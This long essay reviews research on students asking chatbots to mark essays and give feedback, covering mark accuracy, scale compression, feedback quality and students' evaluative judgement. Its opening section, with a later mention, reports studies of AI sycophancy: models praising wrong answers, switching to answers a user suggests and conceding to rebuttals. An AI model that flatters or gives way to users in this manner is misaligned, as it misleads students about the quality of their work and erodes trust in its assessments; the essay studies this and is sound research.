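LLMs tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, and this tendency, called sycophancy, may affect the mark. One likely source is a stage of training in which people compare pairs of replies and the developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues, who examined this link in 2023, also found that the chatbots of the time commented more favourably on the same text when the user claimed to like it, and less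 favourably when the user claimed to dislike it.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found the same tendency in a related task: LLM feedback on statistics exams included praise for answers that were not correct. One comment began "Good work", then reminded the student that an answer is complete only when it covers every part of the question. The praise may be ordinary encouragement, but it could also distract a student from the part that is missing.

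*Check My Work?* (2025) simulated students who mention an answer when they ask a question. Models that changed their answer generally switched to the one the student had mentioned, even when it was wrong, and this happened in almost every subject. The student's suggestion hardly affected the probabilities a model gave to each possible answer when the model was nearly certain, but shifted them towards the suggested answer when it was less certain.

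A model has little reason to be certain of an essay mark. The eyewitness essay could reasonably get 66 or 68, and GPT-5.4's repeat marks for the same assignment sometimes fell in different degree classes. If marks behave like the answers in *Check My Work?*, telling the model "I'm hoping for a First" should change an essay mark more than it would change the answer to a statistics exercise. This is an inference, since the study tested questions with right answers.

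The best evidence on what happens when a user objects has the same limit. *FIGS* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna answer 400 maths and medical questions and then reply to four rebuttals of each answer. After the strongest rebuttal, the study's judge found some sycophancy in 57 of the 400 exchanges, or about 14%. In at least some of these, Luna still reached the correct conclusion but flattered the user, hedged or accepted a false premise. An older scoring method also counted replies as sycophantic if they conceded a small point before rejecting the user's claims, which the *FIGS* judge accepted as harmless politeness. Current models can evidently resist objections about facts most of the time. When a student objects to a mark of 66, however, the model has no fact to rely on, and conceding two marks also looks like politeness.

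Experiments that give a chatbot the same essay with and without "I wrote this" and compare the marks are hard to find. Inflated praise is also difficult to measure, because whether praise is excessive depends on what the work deserves. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) gives an LLM judge a five-point scale that places replies that avoid "necessary criticism by substituting praise" near the worst end. Anyone applying that scale needs to know which criticism was necessary, and a student who needs to ask for feedback doesn't know that.

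Sycophancy would raise a student's mark, but when Corsi and colleagues used models as examiners, the models gave lower marks than the lecturers on average. In an ordinary chat the two effects might partly cancel, or one might be much larger than the other, so a student can't safely correct a chatbot's mark by adding the few points that worked in the experiment.

Asking for harsh feedback may not solve the problem. The nearest evidence comes from prompts that change a model's severity without mentioning the user's feelings, and it suggests that such prompts mostly move all the marks up or down together. Kim found that naming a higher level of study lowered ChatGPT's marks but hardly changed how it ranked the essays. The warning about bunched marks that Corsi and colleagues tried made two models slightly harsher but no more accurate. Mathew and colleagues also found that changes to the prompt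 tended to leave the order of the essays the same.

They also found that the models' comments matched their scores, with more criticism at low scores and more praise at high ones. Telling the model to "be brutal" would therefore probably get the student a lower mark and a longer list of faults, whether the essay is weak or strong. The list may still be useful, but the lower mark is no more trustworthy than the 66.

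### Why the mark can rise from draft to draft

Suppose the student follows the chatbot's advice, pastes in a new version and gets 69, then revises again and gets 72. The essay may well have improved, but the mark would probably have risen for other reasons too.

Most importantly, the chatbot's second verdict is not independent of its first. The chatbot had asked for more recent research, so the student added three papers from the past two years. An LLM bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, which now contains a complaint and a draft that answers it. Seßler and colleagues similarly suggest that GPT-4o's ratings for different criteria rose and fell together because each new rating followed the earlier ones in the same reply. The new draft matches the chatbot's request better, but whether it is a better essay depends on whether the department cared about recent papers.

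The student's revisions can also drift towards whatever the grader rewards. If formal wording and complicated sentences raise AI marks, a student who keeps the changes that raised the mark will end up with more of both, even without meaning to. Corsi and colleagues warn of this incentive to write for the model and not for the discipline. In their data, complicated sentences added less than a mark, so style alone is unlikely to raise a 66 to a 72. Polishing casual prose might raise the mark more, judging by the penalties that Jadhav and colleagues found, though a lecturer might reward that too.

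Chance also affects the mark. When Kay and colleagues had the same essay graded in a fresh chat, the mark typically changed by a point or two. If a student makes five equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest mark, that mark will on average be about 2 points above what the essay usually gets. A long conversation may raise the mark further, as it did in their study, although theirs contained different students' essays, not successive drafts of one.

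To separate improvement in the work from a better fit with the chatbot's preferences, a lecturer would have to mark the first and last drafts without knowing which was which, and someone would have to compare the rise in the lecturer's mark with the rise in the chatbot's. If the chatbot's mark rose by six and the lecturer's by one, most of the apparent progress would have come from fitting the chatbot's preferences. Corsi and colleagues' data can't show whether this happens, because the models marked only the final submitted version of each assignment.

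## Do the AI's comments help a student improve a draft?

The evidence on marks doesn't settle how good a chatbot's comments are, because a chatbot can get the mark wrong and still give good advice. If the psychology student's department would have given the eyewitness essay 58, not the chatbot's 66, the suggestion to criticise the studies instead of only describing them could still be the most useful advice the student gets that week. An accurate 66 could also come with four suggestions that no lecturer would care about.

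### How AI comments compare with a teacher's

The most obvious difference between human and AI feedback is length. The Cambridge-led project behind Corsi and colleagues' study also compared written feedback on psychology work. According to its report, OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, human feedback averaged between 100 and 200 words, and AI feedback was three to eight times longer. At the top of that range, the AI comments would be about as long as the eyewitness essay.

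OpRaise also showed examples of AI and human feedback to nine focus groups, with a total of 14 staff and 11 students. When the AI feedback was as short as the human feedback, participants found it hard to tell them apart. Once they knew which was which, they disagreed about which was better. Some preferred longer, more detailed feedback, while others thought it might put them off. But these are the impressions of 25 people, and a fluent comment can pass for a lecturer's even if it misreads the essay.

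Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *FOXGLOVE*, looked more closely at what the comments cover. They had 14 American writing instructors and four models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two that anyone can download) comment on 69 argumentative essays by pupils in their last year of high school. Following the same instructions, the instructors and models attached each comment to particular sentences, said which part of the argument it concerned, ranked the three most urgent comments and added one comment on the whole essay.

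| | Instructors | The four models |
|---|---|---|
| Comments per essay | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Words per comment | 38 | 87 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.5 | 14.4 |
| Questions per 100 words | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| "I", "we" and similar words per 100 words | 1.26 | 0.03 |

The essays averaged 423 words. GPT-5.2 wrote about 640 words of comments on each one, while an instructor wrote about 190. Instructors commented on about 43% of an essay, but GPT-5.2 and Claude commented on more than 80%. A student who gets comments on most of an essay still has to decide what to revise first.

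The urgency rankings should help with that, but commenters hardly agreed on them. When two commenters, human or AI, picked overlapping sentences and both ranked their comments, the ranks matched 38.5% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had chosen among the three ranks at random.

The instructors did not agree with each other on where to comment either. When Liu and colleagues paired comments by different instructors on the same essay, 17% of the pairs covered overlapping sentences, compared with 18% when they paired an instructor's comment with a model's. So a chatbot that picks out different problems than a lecturer would isn't necessarily wrong, since a second lecturer might pick different ones too.

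Two trained instructors also rated 105 of the comments on seven qualities. The models scored higher on all of them except tone, but Liu and colleagues attribute much of this advantage to length. A longer comment has room for a reason and an example, so the raters may have been right to prefer it, though their ratings don't measure whether a student would do more with it.

The instructions probably made the models look better than they otherwise would, because every comment had to address the argument and none could be about punctuation. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that experts often address larger problems, while LLMs tend to put grammar and syntax first, especially without an explicit rubric, and the psychology student didn't provide one.

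Evidence on accuracy is more limited. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which students, without knowing who had written the comments on their academic writing, rejected more than 40% of the AI's and fewer than 20% of their instructors'. Gülden, Bilge and Kanık Uysal (2026), in *Statistical and qualitative analysis of ChatGPT and human raters*, compared three experts with ChatGPT 3.5 on texts by 14 Turkish undergraduates. The experts were better at explaining and interpreting, while ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, was often repetitive or ambiguous.

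The tone of the comments can also make them less useful. Nelson, at Melbourne Polytechnic, compared ChatGPT-4's feedback with an expert's for 15 first-year trainee teachers and describes a "praise paradox", in which comments that were always positive came to seem excessive. Students can learn very little about their work from praise they would get whatever they handed in.

### When the mark is wrong, the advice may be too

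The chatbot gave its score of 66 and its comments in the same reply, and the two are probably connected, because Mathew and colleagues found that AI comments tend to get more critical as the score falls. They also trained a separate program to predict each AI score using only how much the comments praised and criticised each quality, such as organisation. The predicted score rose with praise and fell with criticism.

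Mathew and colleagues see this as a strength of the models, because it means the comments explain the score coherently. But the scores agreed only weakly with human ones. If a model misjudges an essay, comments that match its score will misdescribe the essay.

Scale compression can make the AI's comments less useful. When the AI gives around 60 to both an essay worth a Third and one worth a First, both writers are likely to get comments suited to a decent essay, with some praise and some things to tidy up. The weaker student may not learn that their essay describes studies without arguing anything. The stronger student may smooth out the unusual argument that would have earned the First.

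Two things weaken this inference. Mathew and colleagues asked each model for a score and an explanation of it, which builds in some of the match between score and comments, though a student who asks for a grade does much the same. They also measured the balance of praise and criticism, not whether any particular criticism was right. An essay scored too high could get too little criticism, but the criticism it did get could still be right.

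### Does the next draft get better?

AI comments seem to be better than none. *Teacher, peer, or AI?* (Weidlich, Gotsch and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial by Meyer and colleagues in which pupils who got LLM feedback revised their texts better, and were more motivated, than pupils who got no feedback. That may be the relevant comparison for someone working the evening before a deadline, when often nobody else is available to comment.

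Scherer, Graham and Busse (2026), in *Can algorithm-based feedback help students to write better?*, pooled 33 studies of automated feedback at secondary schools and universities, published between 2011 and 2024. They report results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations; 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Automated feedback improved writing by 0.36 overall. The improvement in grammar and spelling fell from 0.31 to 0.02 by the time of later tests, while the improvement in structure, content and coherence lasted (0.31, then 0.54).

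Most of that period came before ChatGPT. The pooled effect of feedback was statistically significant for Grammarly and Pigai, two writing tools, but not for ChatGPT. However, Scherer and colleagues found no significant difference between the tools, and results for ChatGPT up to 2024 can't show much about today's models, so these findings aren't a good reason for a student to choose Grammarly over ChatGPT.

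Comparisons with human feedback don't establish that AI feedback is equally effective. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) pooled 41 studies with 4,813 students and found a small, non-significant advantage for AI in learning performance (g = 0.25, 95% CI −0.11 to 0.60). It concludes that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback, but the data fit anything from a slight disadvantage to a sizeable advantage. Results also varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any one classroom.

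In one of the more careful experiments, Weidlich and colleagues randomly assigned 90 students in a lecture course to receive feedback from a teacher, another student or an LLM, without telling them which. Students rated the teachers' feedback as less fair and harder to accept than the other two kinds, and were less willing to revise in response to it. Yet the teachers' feedback led to the largest improvements in scientific argument and formal quality, while the LLM's feedback led to the smallest improvement overall.

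That result casts doubt on surveys that ask students how helpful AI feedback is, since the comments these students liked least helped them most. It also makes it harder to interpret the finding that students reject more AI comments than instructors' comments, because students may reject comments they dislike as well as comments that are wrong. The experiment was small, with about 30 students per group, and a more recent model might have done better.

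Better comments don't guarantee better revisions. In *Generative AI offers more, but students revise less* (2026), 70 graduate students wrote an argumentative essay and revised it after feedback from a teacher or from an AI. One AI prompt simply asked for feedback, and the other used chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step. The step-by-step prompt produced the feedback rated highest on a rubric for arguments, but the students who got it did not improve their essays significantly more than those who got lower-rated comments from a teacher.

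The quality of the AI's feedback also depended on how good the essay was, while the quality of the teachers' feedback did not. This fits the worry about misjudged essays, since students need good advice whether or not their draft is already good.

### A larger trial and its circular measure

The largest of these experiments, by Lu and colleagues, had the most encouraging result. It involved 354 students in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan in early 2025. Each student wrote two essays, revising a draft of each after getting comments from a teaching assistant. For one of the essays, the teaching assistants also had suggestions from GPT-4o.

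GPT-4o worked through a detailed rubric one item at a time. For each item, it found the relevant sentences, judged whether they met the requirement and drafted a comment, phrased as a question if something was missing. For example, a student who had considered only how a tax would affect consumers might read "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?" The teaching assistants could use, edit or ignore each suggestion, and students saw only comments that a human had approved.

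After adjusting for the quality of the first draft, essays revised with the AI's help scored about five percentage points higher, or roughly two more rubric items. Lu and colleagues put the effect at 0.50 standard deviations. Five points is about 0.3 standard deviations of the final scores, so they probably used the smaller standard deviation that remains after adjusting for other factors.

But GPT-4o also produced the scores, using the same rubric and procedure as for the suggestions. The scores could have risen because the essays better matched GPT-4o's interpretation of the rubric, including any mistakes in that interpretation, just as a chatbot's mark can rise when a student follows its advice.

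Lu and colleagues considered this problem, noting that models are known to favour text they wrote themselves, whereas students wrote these essays and the comments did not give away the answers. A human expert also spent more than 13 hours judging 60 of the essays, and GPT-4o agreed with 84.6% of the expert's judgements. The scores are therefore probably not meaningless, but the errors may not have fallen evenly on the two groups, and a gap of five points is small next to an error rate of 15%. Blind human marking of all the final drafts could have settled the matter.

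Even if the five points are real, they don't show what a chatbot does for a student working alone. The AI's suggestions led the teaching assistants to write more comments, an average of 10.5 instead of 6.6 on the first assignment and 15.1 instead of 7.5 on the second. Trained people who had done very well on the course checked every suggestion. The instructors also had to rewrite their rubric for the model. "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" was clear to a teaching assistant who knew the course, but for GPT-4o they had to specify which losses the student had to explain. The psychology student had no trained readers and no such rubric.

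### What a person's comment adds

Corbin, Tai and Flenady (2025) argue in *Understanding the place and value of GenAI feedback* that AI feedback would lack the shared risk of feedback between people even if it were more accurate. When a lecturer comments on a student's work, the lecturer judges the work and the student can judge the lecturer's ability to assess it. Corbin and colleagues think that trust depends on this shared risk, and that students use feedback well when they trust the person giving it.

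Corbin and colleagues draw on the philosophers Axel Honneth and Robert Brandom to argue that recognition by others partly makes us who we are. A student can privately believe that they are good at critical thinking, but to have that standing in psychology, they need people who already have standing in the field to treat them as good at it. A lecturer who writes "this is a serious objection to the study" informs the student and also acknowledges them as someone who can make serious objections. A chatbot can write the same sentence, but it has no standing to give and has never worked hard on an essay. Corbin and colleagues call feedback between people "recognitive" and AI feedback "extra-recognitive".

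The difference does not depend on how much information the comment contains. A lecturer who only ticks the paragraphs gives the student far less information than a chatbot would. On this account, though, the ticks are still recognitive feedback, done badly, because the lecturer owed the student a proper reading and did not give one, and a chatbot can't fail a student in that way.

One student at Manchester Met told OpRaise's researchers that someone who worked hard and got terrible feedback from an AI might feel that "their work hasn't been received by anyone of importance".

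Yet many students like the absence that Corbin and colleagues point out. The students surveyed by Henderson and colleagues found AI less risky to ask than a teacher, presumably because nobody is there to think less of them. A student can paste in a bad draft, or ask for the third time what "critical evaluation" means, and keep the exchange private. Corbin and colleagues accept this, and describe AI feedback as a "sandbox" in which students can try things without fear of judgement and gain the confidence to approach a teacher.

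They object mainly to universities replacing human feedback with AI, which the psychology student isn't doing. The department will still read the essay, but its comments will arrive after the deadline and may run to only 100 or 200 words. The student may therefore rarely get the dialogue that the argument describes.

It is also unclear whether recognition makes the next draft better or matters for other reasons. In the experiment by Weidlich and colleagues, students did not know whether a person had written their comments, yet the teachers' comments led to the best revisions. That advantage must have come from what the comments said, not from knowing that a teacher had read the work. Weidlich and colleagues also cite a study in which students lowered their opinion of AI feedback after learning its source, but that finding concerns their opinions, not their revisions. A direct test would give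 students identical comments, attributed to either a lecturer or a chatbot, and compare their revisions.

Feedback can also feel personal when software has assembled it. *Can automation make feedback feel more human?* (Dang and Nguyen, 2026) describes a system used on an economics module with more than 700 students. Markers judged the work, and a spreadsheet built the feedback from a bank of shared comments. Students found the feedback personal because it was specific to their answers. A human had read every answer, so this doesn't refute Corbin and colleagues. But it suggests that students may recognise attention mainly by how detailed the feedback is, and a chatbot can produce a lot of detail.

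Recognition might matter more over a whole degree than over one draft, for instance by keeping a student interested in the subject. These experiments could not have detected that, because they mostly stopped at the revised essay. Lu and colleagues also gave students an optional test on the same economics the day after the final draft was due. The AI-assisted group's essays had scored higher, but its test results were not significantly different. Scherer and colleagues likewise found that little of the improvement carried over to new writing tasks. A better second draft of the eyewitness essay therefore does not show that the student could have improved it without the chatbot.

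## How do people learn to judge the quality of their own work?

To improve the eyewitness essay without help, the psychology student would have to notice that it describes studies without criticising them, know that the department considers this a fault, and have some idea how to fix it. In *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (1989), Sadler tried to explain why students often can't do this, twenty years before he argued that rubrics can't fully define a standard. The paper starts from the puzzling observation that many students improve very little even when teachers give them regular, accurate judgements of their work.

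Sadler argued that students improve only if they know the standard they are aiming for, compare their own work with it, and do something that closes the gap. All three have to happen together, because writers judge and adjust their work as they write, not only in a check at the end. For Sadler, information about the gap counts as feedback only if somebody uses it to change the gap, so a mark of 66 on its own rarely qualifies. Sadler thought a grade could even do harm by drawing attention away from the criteria behind it.

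The standard is hard to know because much of it exists only in teachers' heads. Sadler collected at least 50 criteria for written work from published sources, from accuracy to flair. A marker uses only a few of them at a time and brings in others when an essay does something unexpected. For example, a psychology lecturer may never think about tone until an essay jokes about a victim. Even when a lecturer tells a student that an essay lacks "coherence", the student may not know what coherence requires in psychology. Sadler therefore thought students had to learn the standard as apprentices do, by judging a lot of work alongside someone who already judges well.

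Being able to judge work well doesn't guarantee being able to produce it. A student can see that a paragraph is weak without knowing how to strengthen it, which is why Sadler lists closing the gap between the current work and the standard as a separate condition.

Later researchers call the ability to judge the quality of work evaluative judgement. Tai, Ajjawi and colleagues (2018) argue in *Developing evaluative judgement* that universities should aim to develop it. Its two components, understanding what quality is and judging a particular piece of work, correspond closely to Sadler's first two conditions.

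Feedback literacy is broader. Carless and Boud (2018), in *The development of student feedback literacy*, divide it into four parts:

- appreciating feedback, which includes recognising that it can come from many sources and that the student has to do something with it
- making judgements about one's own work and other people's
- managing emotions, for instance by not becoming defensive when comments are critical
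- taking action on the comments

The psychology student does well on most of this list. They looked for feedback without being told to, risked hearing bad news, and plan to spend the evening revising, but they didn't make a judgement themselves.

In *The power of internal feedback* (2021), David Nicol of the University of Glasgow argues that students generate feedback themselves whenever they compare what they know or have done with some reference information, such as a teacher's comment, another student's essay, a journal article or the memory of an earlier assignment. On this account, the chatbot's advice to criticise the studies becomes feedback only when the student goes back to a paragraph, compares it with the advice and sees what is missing.

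### Practising judgement

If Sadler is right, students need to judge a lot of work. *Creating an agenda for developing students' evaluative judgement* (Boud, Dawson and colleagues, 2018) describes an exercise that Graham Gibbs devised in the 1970s. First-year students read several essays written for an assignment like their own, agree in small groups which is best, and list exactly what makes it better, so they produce their own criteria. Sadler adds that students need several examples of the same standard. Two essays can both deserve a mark of 68 for different reasons, and a student who has seen only one of them may mistake its features for the standard.

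Reviewing other students' drafts gives similar practice. It suits essay subjects especially well because students there usually write alone and rarely see each other's work, unlike students in a studio or workshop. The drafts answer the same question and show a wide range of faults, and Sadler points out that people are less defensive about work they didn't write. Carless and Boud report that students often learn more from giving comments than from receiving them, since the reviewer has to apply the criteria, work out what is wrong and suggest a solution. They also warn that these gains are unlikely without training.

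Self-assessment is difficult. Carless and Boud note that lower-achieving students are often relatively weak at it and tend to confuse effort with quality. Boud and colleagues think the most common bias is wanting to have done well, and they observe that many students who mark themselves against a model answer are tempted to give themselves the benefit of the doubt. Students therefore need to find out how far their judgement is from an expert's. In one exercise that Boud and colleagues have used, students hand in their assignment with a written explanation of how it meets each of the agreed criteria. The marker then comments only on how well they judged their work.

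A student could record these differences. Suppose the psychology student predicts 70, 58 and 64 for three essays and the department gives all three 64. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* explains two ways to score such predictions. Bias is the prediction minus the expert's mark. The average bias here is zero, so the student is neither overconfident nor underconfident overall. Absolute accuracy is the square of that difference, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel, and it shows that two of the three predictions were wrong, each by six marks.

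### Does practice make students more accurate?

Researchers recommend these exercises more often than they measure their effect on accuracy. One of the closest measurements comes from Nicol and McCallum's *Making internal feedback explicit* (2021), a study of a first-year accounting course at a UK university. Each student wrote a 500-word essay, then reviewed three other essays one after another. After each review, they wrote about what the comparison had taught them about their own essay. They then did the same with two classmates' comments on their work. The teacher also commented on every essay, but the students didn't see those comments.

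Nicol and McCallum analysed the writing of 41 students to see when each had identified every improvement the teacher had suggested:

| After comparing their essay with | Students who had matched all the teacher's points |
|---|---|
| One other essay | 7 of 41 |
| Two other essays | 19 of 41 |
| Three other essays | 27 of 41 |
| Three other essays and classmates' comments | 37 of 41 |

Two thirds of the students thus found everything the teacher would have told them just by comparing essays. However, the count is cumulative, so it could only go up. The students also wrote between 2.5 and 12 times as much as the teacher, and someone who lists twelve faults is quite likely to include the teacher's three. The figures show that students can find the right problems, but not that they can tell which ones matter most or what mark the essay deserves.

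In the same study, Nicol and McCallum asked the students after the third review to rank all four essays, including their own. Of the 38 who did, 32 put the other three essays in the right order, which someone guessing would do about one time in six. Their main difficulty was placing their own essay. So after a short course of practice, these students were better at judging other people's work than their own, whereas the psychology student needs to judge their own.

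There is some evidence from medicine that self-judgement improves too. In *The evolution of self and hetero-evaluation of repeated high fidelity simulation scenarios*, anaesthesia trainees led a team through the same simulated emergency four times, with a debriefing after each. The trainees rated their own performance, and two experts rated it from video. The trainees overestimated themselves in the first two simulations but not in the last two. This fits the theory, but students, unlike these trainees, rarely repeat the same task, and Boud and colleagues mention evidence that students' judgement slips a little when they move to a new kind of assignment.

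Practice may help people judge their own work partly by changing what they look at. In *Can written prompts help medical residents to accurately monitor their own communication*, one group of residents had prompts that told them to ask whether what they said to a patient had served its purpose. After a mock exam, 68% of their self-judgements were of this kind, compared with 9% among residents with ordinary prompts, who mostly asked whether they had covered the content or performed a technique well. A student makes the same sort of mistake by checking that an essay mentions all the main studies but not whether those studies support the argument. However, these percentages don't show whether the first group's judgements were more accurate.

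The case for practice therefore rests on a plausible theory and a few encouraging results, but it is much less certain how much practice improves students' estimates of their essay marks.

### Asking for the grade first

The psychology student could have judged the essay before opening the chatbot. The table shows what happens to each of Sadler's conditions when the student judges the essay first and when the student doesn't.

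| Sadler's condition | The student asks for the grade first | The student judges first |
|---|---|---|
| Know the standard | The chatbot applies some standard, which the student doesn't see | The student reads the department's criteria and works out what a 2:1 requires |
| Compare the work with it | The chatbot makes the comparison | The student decides on 62, because one section only describes studies, and then asks the chatbot |
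| Close the gap | The student revises from the chatbot's list | The student revises from their own list and whatever they accept from the chatbot's |

When the student asks first, the comparison disappears almost completely. They might still learn a good deal from rewriting a section to criticise the evidence, but they haven't found out whether they would have spotted the problem. They also can't easily judge the essay afterwards, because they already have the 66 in mind, like a second marker who can see the first mark.

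If the student judges first, they can compare their own 62 with the chatbot's 66. A four-mark difference doesn't mean much, given how far AI marks stray from lecturers'. Differences in the reasons for the marks are more useful. If the chatbot criticises the conclusion and the student had thought it was fine, they can reread it and decide which judgement is right. They still won't know how good their estimate was until the department returns its own mark, and even that is one lecturer's opinion.

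### The argument for erosion

Some educators worry that students who get verdicts from AI will become worse judges of quality. RMIT's *Preparing Learners to Think Beyond the Output*, from an Australian university, makes a related point about subject knowledge, which good judgement depends on: generative AI lets beginners bypass the effort of acquiring it. As applied to an AI grader, the argument goes like this:

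1. Students get better at judging work by practising.
2. A student who has an AI grader judge the work doesn't get that practice.
3. So the student's judgement develops less than it would have done.

"Erosion" is a slightly misleading name, because the argument is about students failing to develop the ability to judge quality. A first-year student who has never been able to tell a 58 from a 68 has no such ability to lose. An experienced lecturer who stopped marking might lose some of it, but showing that would need a separate argument.

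The first premise is reasonable, but all the exercises described above give students something to compare their judgement with, such as a better essay, a classmate's opinion or an expert's rating. A student who judged forty drafts without ever learning what anyone else thought of them might become more confident but no more accurate. *Development of a diagnostic instrument for the assessment of teaching competencies* summarises research showing that the least competent people are usually among the least accurate about themselves, and that information about the standard and chances to compare help them improve. Boud and colleagues also stress that judgement isn't a general skill that a student learns once, so practice at judging psychology essays may do little for judging lab reports.

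The second premise is weaker, because a student who asks for a verdict can still judge their work in other ways. Writing 1,500 words involves hundreds of small decisions about whether a sentence is clear or an example is worth including, and Sadler cared most about this kind of judgement. A student who pastes each paragraph into an AI as they finish it delegates far more of these decisions than one who writes the whole essay before asking for a mark, though both would answer "yes" to a survey asking whether they use AI for feedback.

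The student also has to decide what to do with the chatbot's comments, such as whether to look for newer papers, and that is itself a judgement about quality. Bearman, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Developing evaluative judgement for a time of generative artificial intelligence*, regard this as essentially the same kind of appraisal that students make of information from teachers or other students. But they warn against assuming that using AI develops students' judgement, since a student who understands the subject poorly may accept whatever sounds persuasive. They also say that AI could inhibit the development of judgement if students rely on it instead of judging for themselves.

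Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, found that first-year students in Estonia became more critical of AI feedback over 13 assignments. This was a change in the group as a whole, and it may partly reflect boredom.

Finally, the conclusion depends on what the student would have done without a chatbot. A student who would have reread the essay against the rubric and argued with a friend about it misses useful practice by asking for a grade, but one who would have handed it in without looking at it again loses very little.

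### Would faster feedback give students more practice?

The strongest objection to the argument is that students relied on other people to judge their work long before AI. Sadler argued in 1989 that detailed advice from teachers kept students dependent on them, even when students followed it and improved. He also blamed the way courses were organised. Modules were often too short for students to hand in work, get it back, improve it and try again, and students who got credit for every assignment came to think that work without credit wasn't worth doing. On this view, chatbots have only taken over judging that lecturers were already doing too much of.

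A chatbot could even teach students more about judging their work than a lecturer's marking does. If a module sets two essays a term, students can compare their own estimate with a lecturer's only twice, and each time the lecturer's arrives weeks later, after they have forgotten what they thought of the essay. With a chatbot, they could estimate the quality of every draft and check that estimate the same evening. If Nicol is right that people learn from comparisons, and that the comparison needn't be with a teacher's comment, more comparisons should mean more learning.

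I accept the first half of this objection as history, but it doesn't settle whether AI makes the dependence worse. Lecturers are scarce and don't read drafts at eleven at night, so a student who depends on them still has to decide alone whether a draft is ready. A student with a chatbot never has to make that decision unaided, because the chatbot is always available. Students used to get some of their practice at judging drafts only because they had nobody to ask.

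Scale compression, the chatbot's tendency to give marks too close to the middle, can mislead students who use those marks to check their own judgment. A student who correctly thinks their essay is worth 48 might see a 57 and conclude that they had been too harsh, while one who correctly thinks theirs is worth 74 might see a 64 and conclude that they had been too generous. If both trusted the chatbot and adjusted, they would learn to expect a mark near 60 for every essay, and checking more drafts would reinforce the error.

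Nicol and McCallum found that students learned from weak essays as well as strong ones, so reference information needn't be excellent. But a weak essay is a real example of weak work, so comparing it with one's own can't mislead in the way that a wrong mark can. In the study of mathematics student teachers, feedback that didn't match their performance changed how capable they felt but not how accurately they assessed themselves. This suggests that poor feedback may not harm students' judgement, though it also gives less reason to hope that frequent marks will improve it. The chatbot's comments are probably more useful than its marks for learning to judge quality, because the student can check a comment against the essay.

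The objection also assumes that students will make the comparisons. Nicol distinguishes sharply between telling students to look at a resource and asking them to compare it deliberately with their work and write down the result. Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter*, followed 13,037 students through three versions of a system that gave AI comments on learning materials they had written. When students only received the comments, the estimated probability that they took them up was 14.1%. It was 0.1% when they could choose to discuss the comments with the AI, and 26.2% when the system prompted them to pick out suggestions, judge their relevance and discuss the ones they had picked.

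Different cohorts used the three versions, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Students who used the third version were also more confident in their self-assessments, though not necessarily more accurate. Still, very few students did the extra thinking just because it was available. A chatbot could give the psychology student dozens of chances to practise, but most students in an ordinary chat window would probably accept the mark and start editing.

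### What students now have to judge

Students also have to judge what the AI produces. This is the most obvious of the three connections that Bearman and colleagues identify between evaluative judgement and generative AI. A reply may contain made-up facts, or it may be accurate but too generic, biased or based on outdated assumptions. Bearman and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a sonnet for a colleague's birthday. The AI can follow the rules of rhyme and metre, but the person has to decide whether the poem works.

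Students also need to judge how they are using the AI. For example, a psychology student who wrote a five-word prompt and included no rubric might notice that the AI's grade was unlikely to match the department's mark. Students also need to know when to stop using the AI or not use it at all, however good its feedback is, because an assignment may forbid it or they may not know where the company will store their essay.

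The third use is to have the AI check the student's own judgement. Bearman and colleagues suggest that students ask whether they have appraised their work accurately, as well as whether it is good enough. The psychology student would give the chatbot the essay, their 62 and their reasons, and ask what they had missed. They needn't treat the answer as expert. Arguing with a dubious verdict can help a student put their own view into words, and it is easier to tell a chatbot it is wrong than to tell a lecturer. Bearman and colleagues warn that sycophancy is a risk here too. A student who shows the chatbot a 62 may get something close to 62 back, which would be very weak evidence that their mark was accurate.

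Another risk is that students' standards for good work will gradually come to resemble those reflected in the AI's output. Bearman and colleagues expect that the text these models are trained on mostly reflects the perspective of richer countries, and that students who learn what quality means while working with AI will absorb some of that perspective.

All of this is hard for a beginner. The psychology student can reject the advice about recent research only if they know what their department expects, and a student who knew the standard that well would have less reason to ask a chatbot. Bearman and colleagues suggest that students keep checking AI judgements against those of teachers and other students, and against examples of real work, across subjects and over several years of a degree.

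## Does relying on AI feedback weaken that ability?

Suppose the psychology student asks a chatbot to grade every draft for the rest of the degree. By the final year they might have lost some of their ability to judge quality, and be worse at telling a 58 from a 68 than they were at the start. Or they might be no worse than before, but have failed to develop the ability they would have gained by judging their own drafts. They might also still judge essays well when left alone, but not bother when a chatbot will do it.

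Each claim needs different evidence:

| Claim | What researchers would have to observe |
|---|---|
| Lost | Without AI, the same students judge work less accurately after a period of relying on it than they did before |
| Never develops | Students who rely on AI improve less than similar students who don't |
| Present but unused | Students judge work well without AI, but stop judging it, or accept wrong verdicts, when AI is available |

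*AI Use for Medical Students*, a systematic review by Turney, Young and colleagues, distinguishes "deskilling" (losing a skill) from "upskilling inhibition" (never developing it). Leaving judgement unused is less serious than either, because the student can still use it in an exam hall.

Hardly anyone has tested these claims on judgements of essays. Researchers have mostly measured how well people write, solve problems or diagnose patients after using AI, which is only indirect evidence of how well a student judges work.

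### Thirteen essays with AI comments

The semester-long study by Karjus and colleagues comes closest, because its students had to judge a chatbot's comments every week. The students were first-year humanities students in Estonia taking a course on digital skills. For each of 13 assignments, they wrote 300 to 350 words about the lecture, pasted the text into a chatbot with a prompt shared by the whole course, and wrote a sentence or two on whether the comments were useful. The researchers collected 2,988 complete sets from 283 students and had GPT-5.4 sort the students' verdicts by theme.

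The share of verdicts that described the comments as giving a usable suggestion or a clear next step fell from 67% on the first assignment to 43% on the last. Complaints that the chatbot had misread the essay or misunderstood the task peaked at 19% on the twelfth assignment. This happened even though Karjus and colleagues had successfully rewritten the shared prompt after the fourth assignment to make the comments more concrete.

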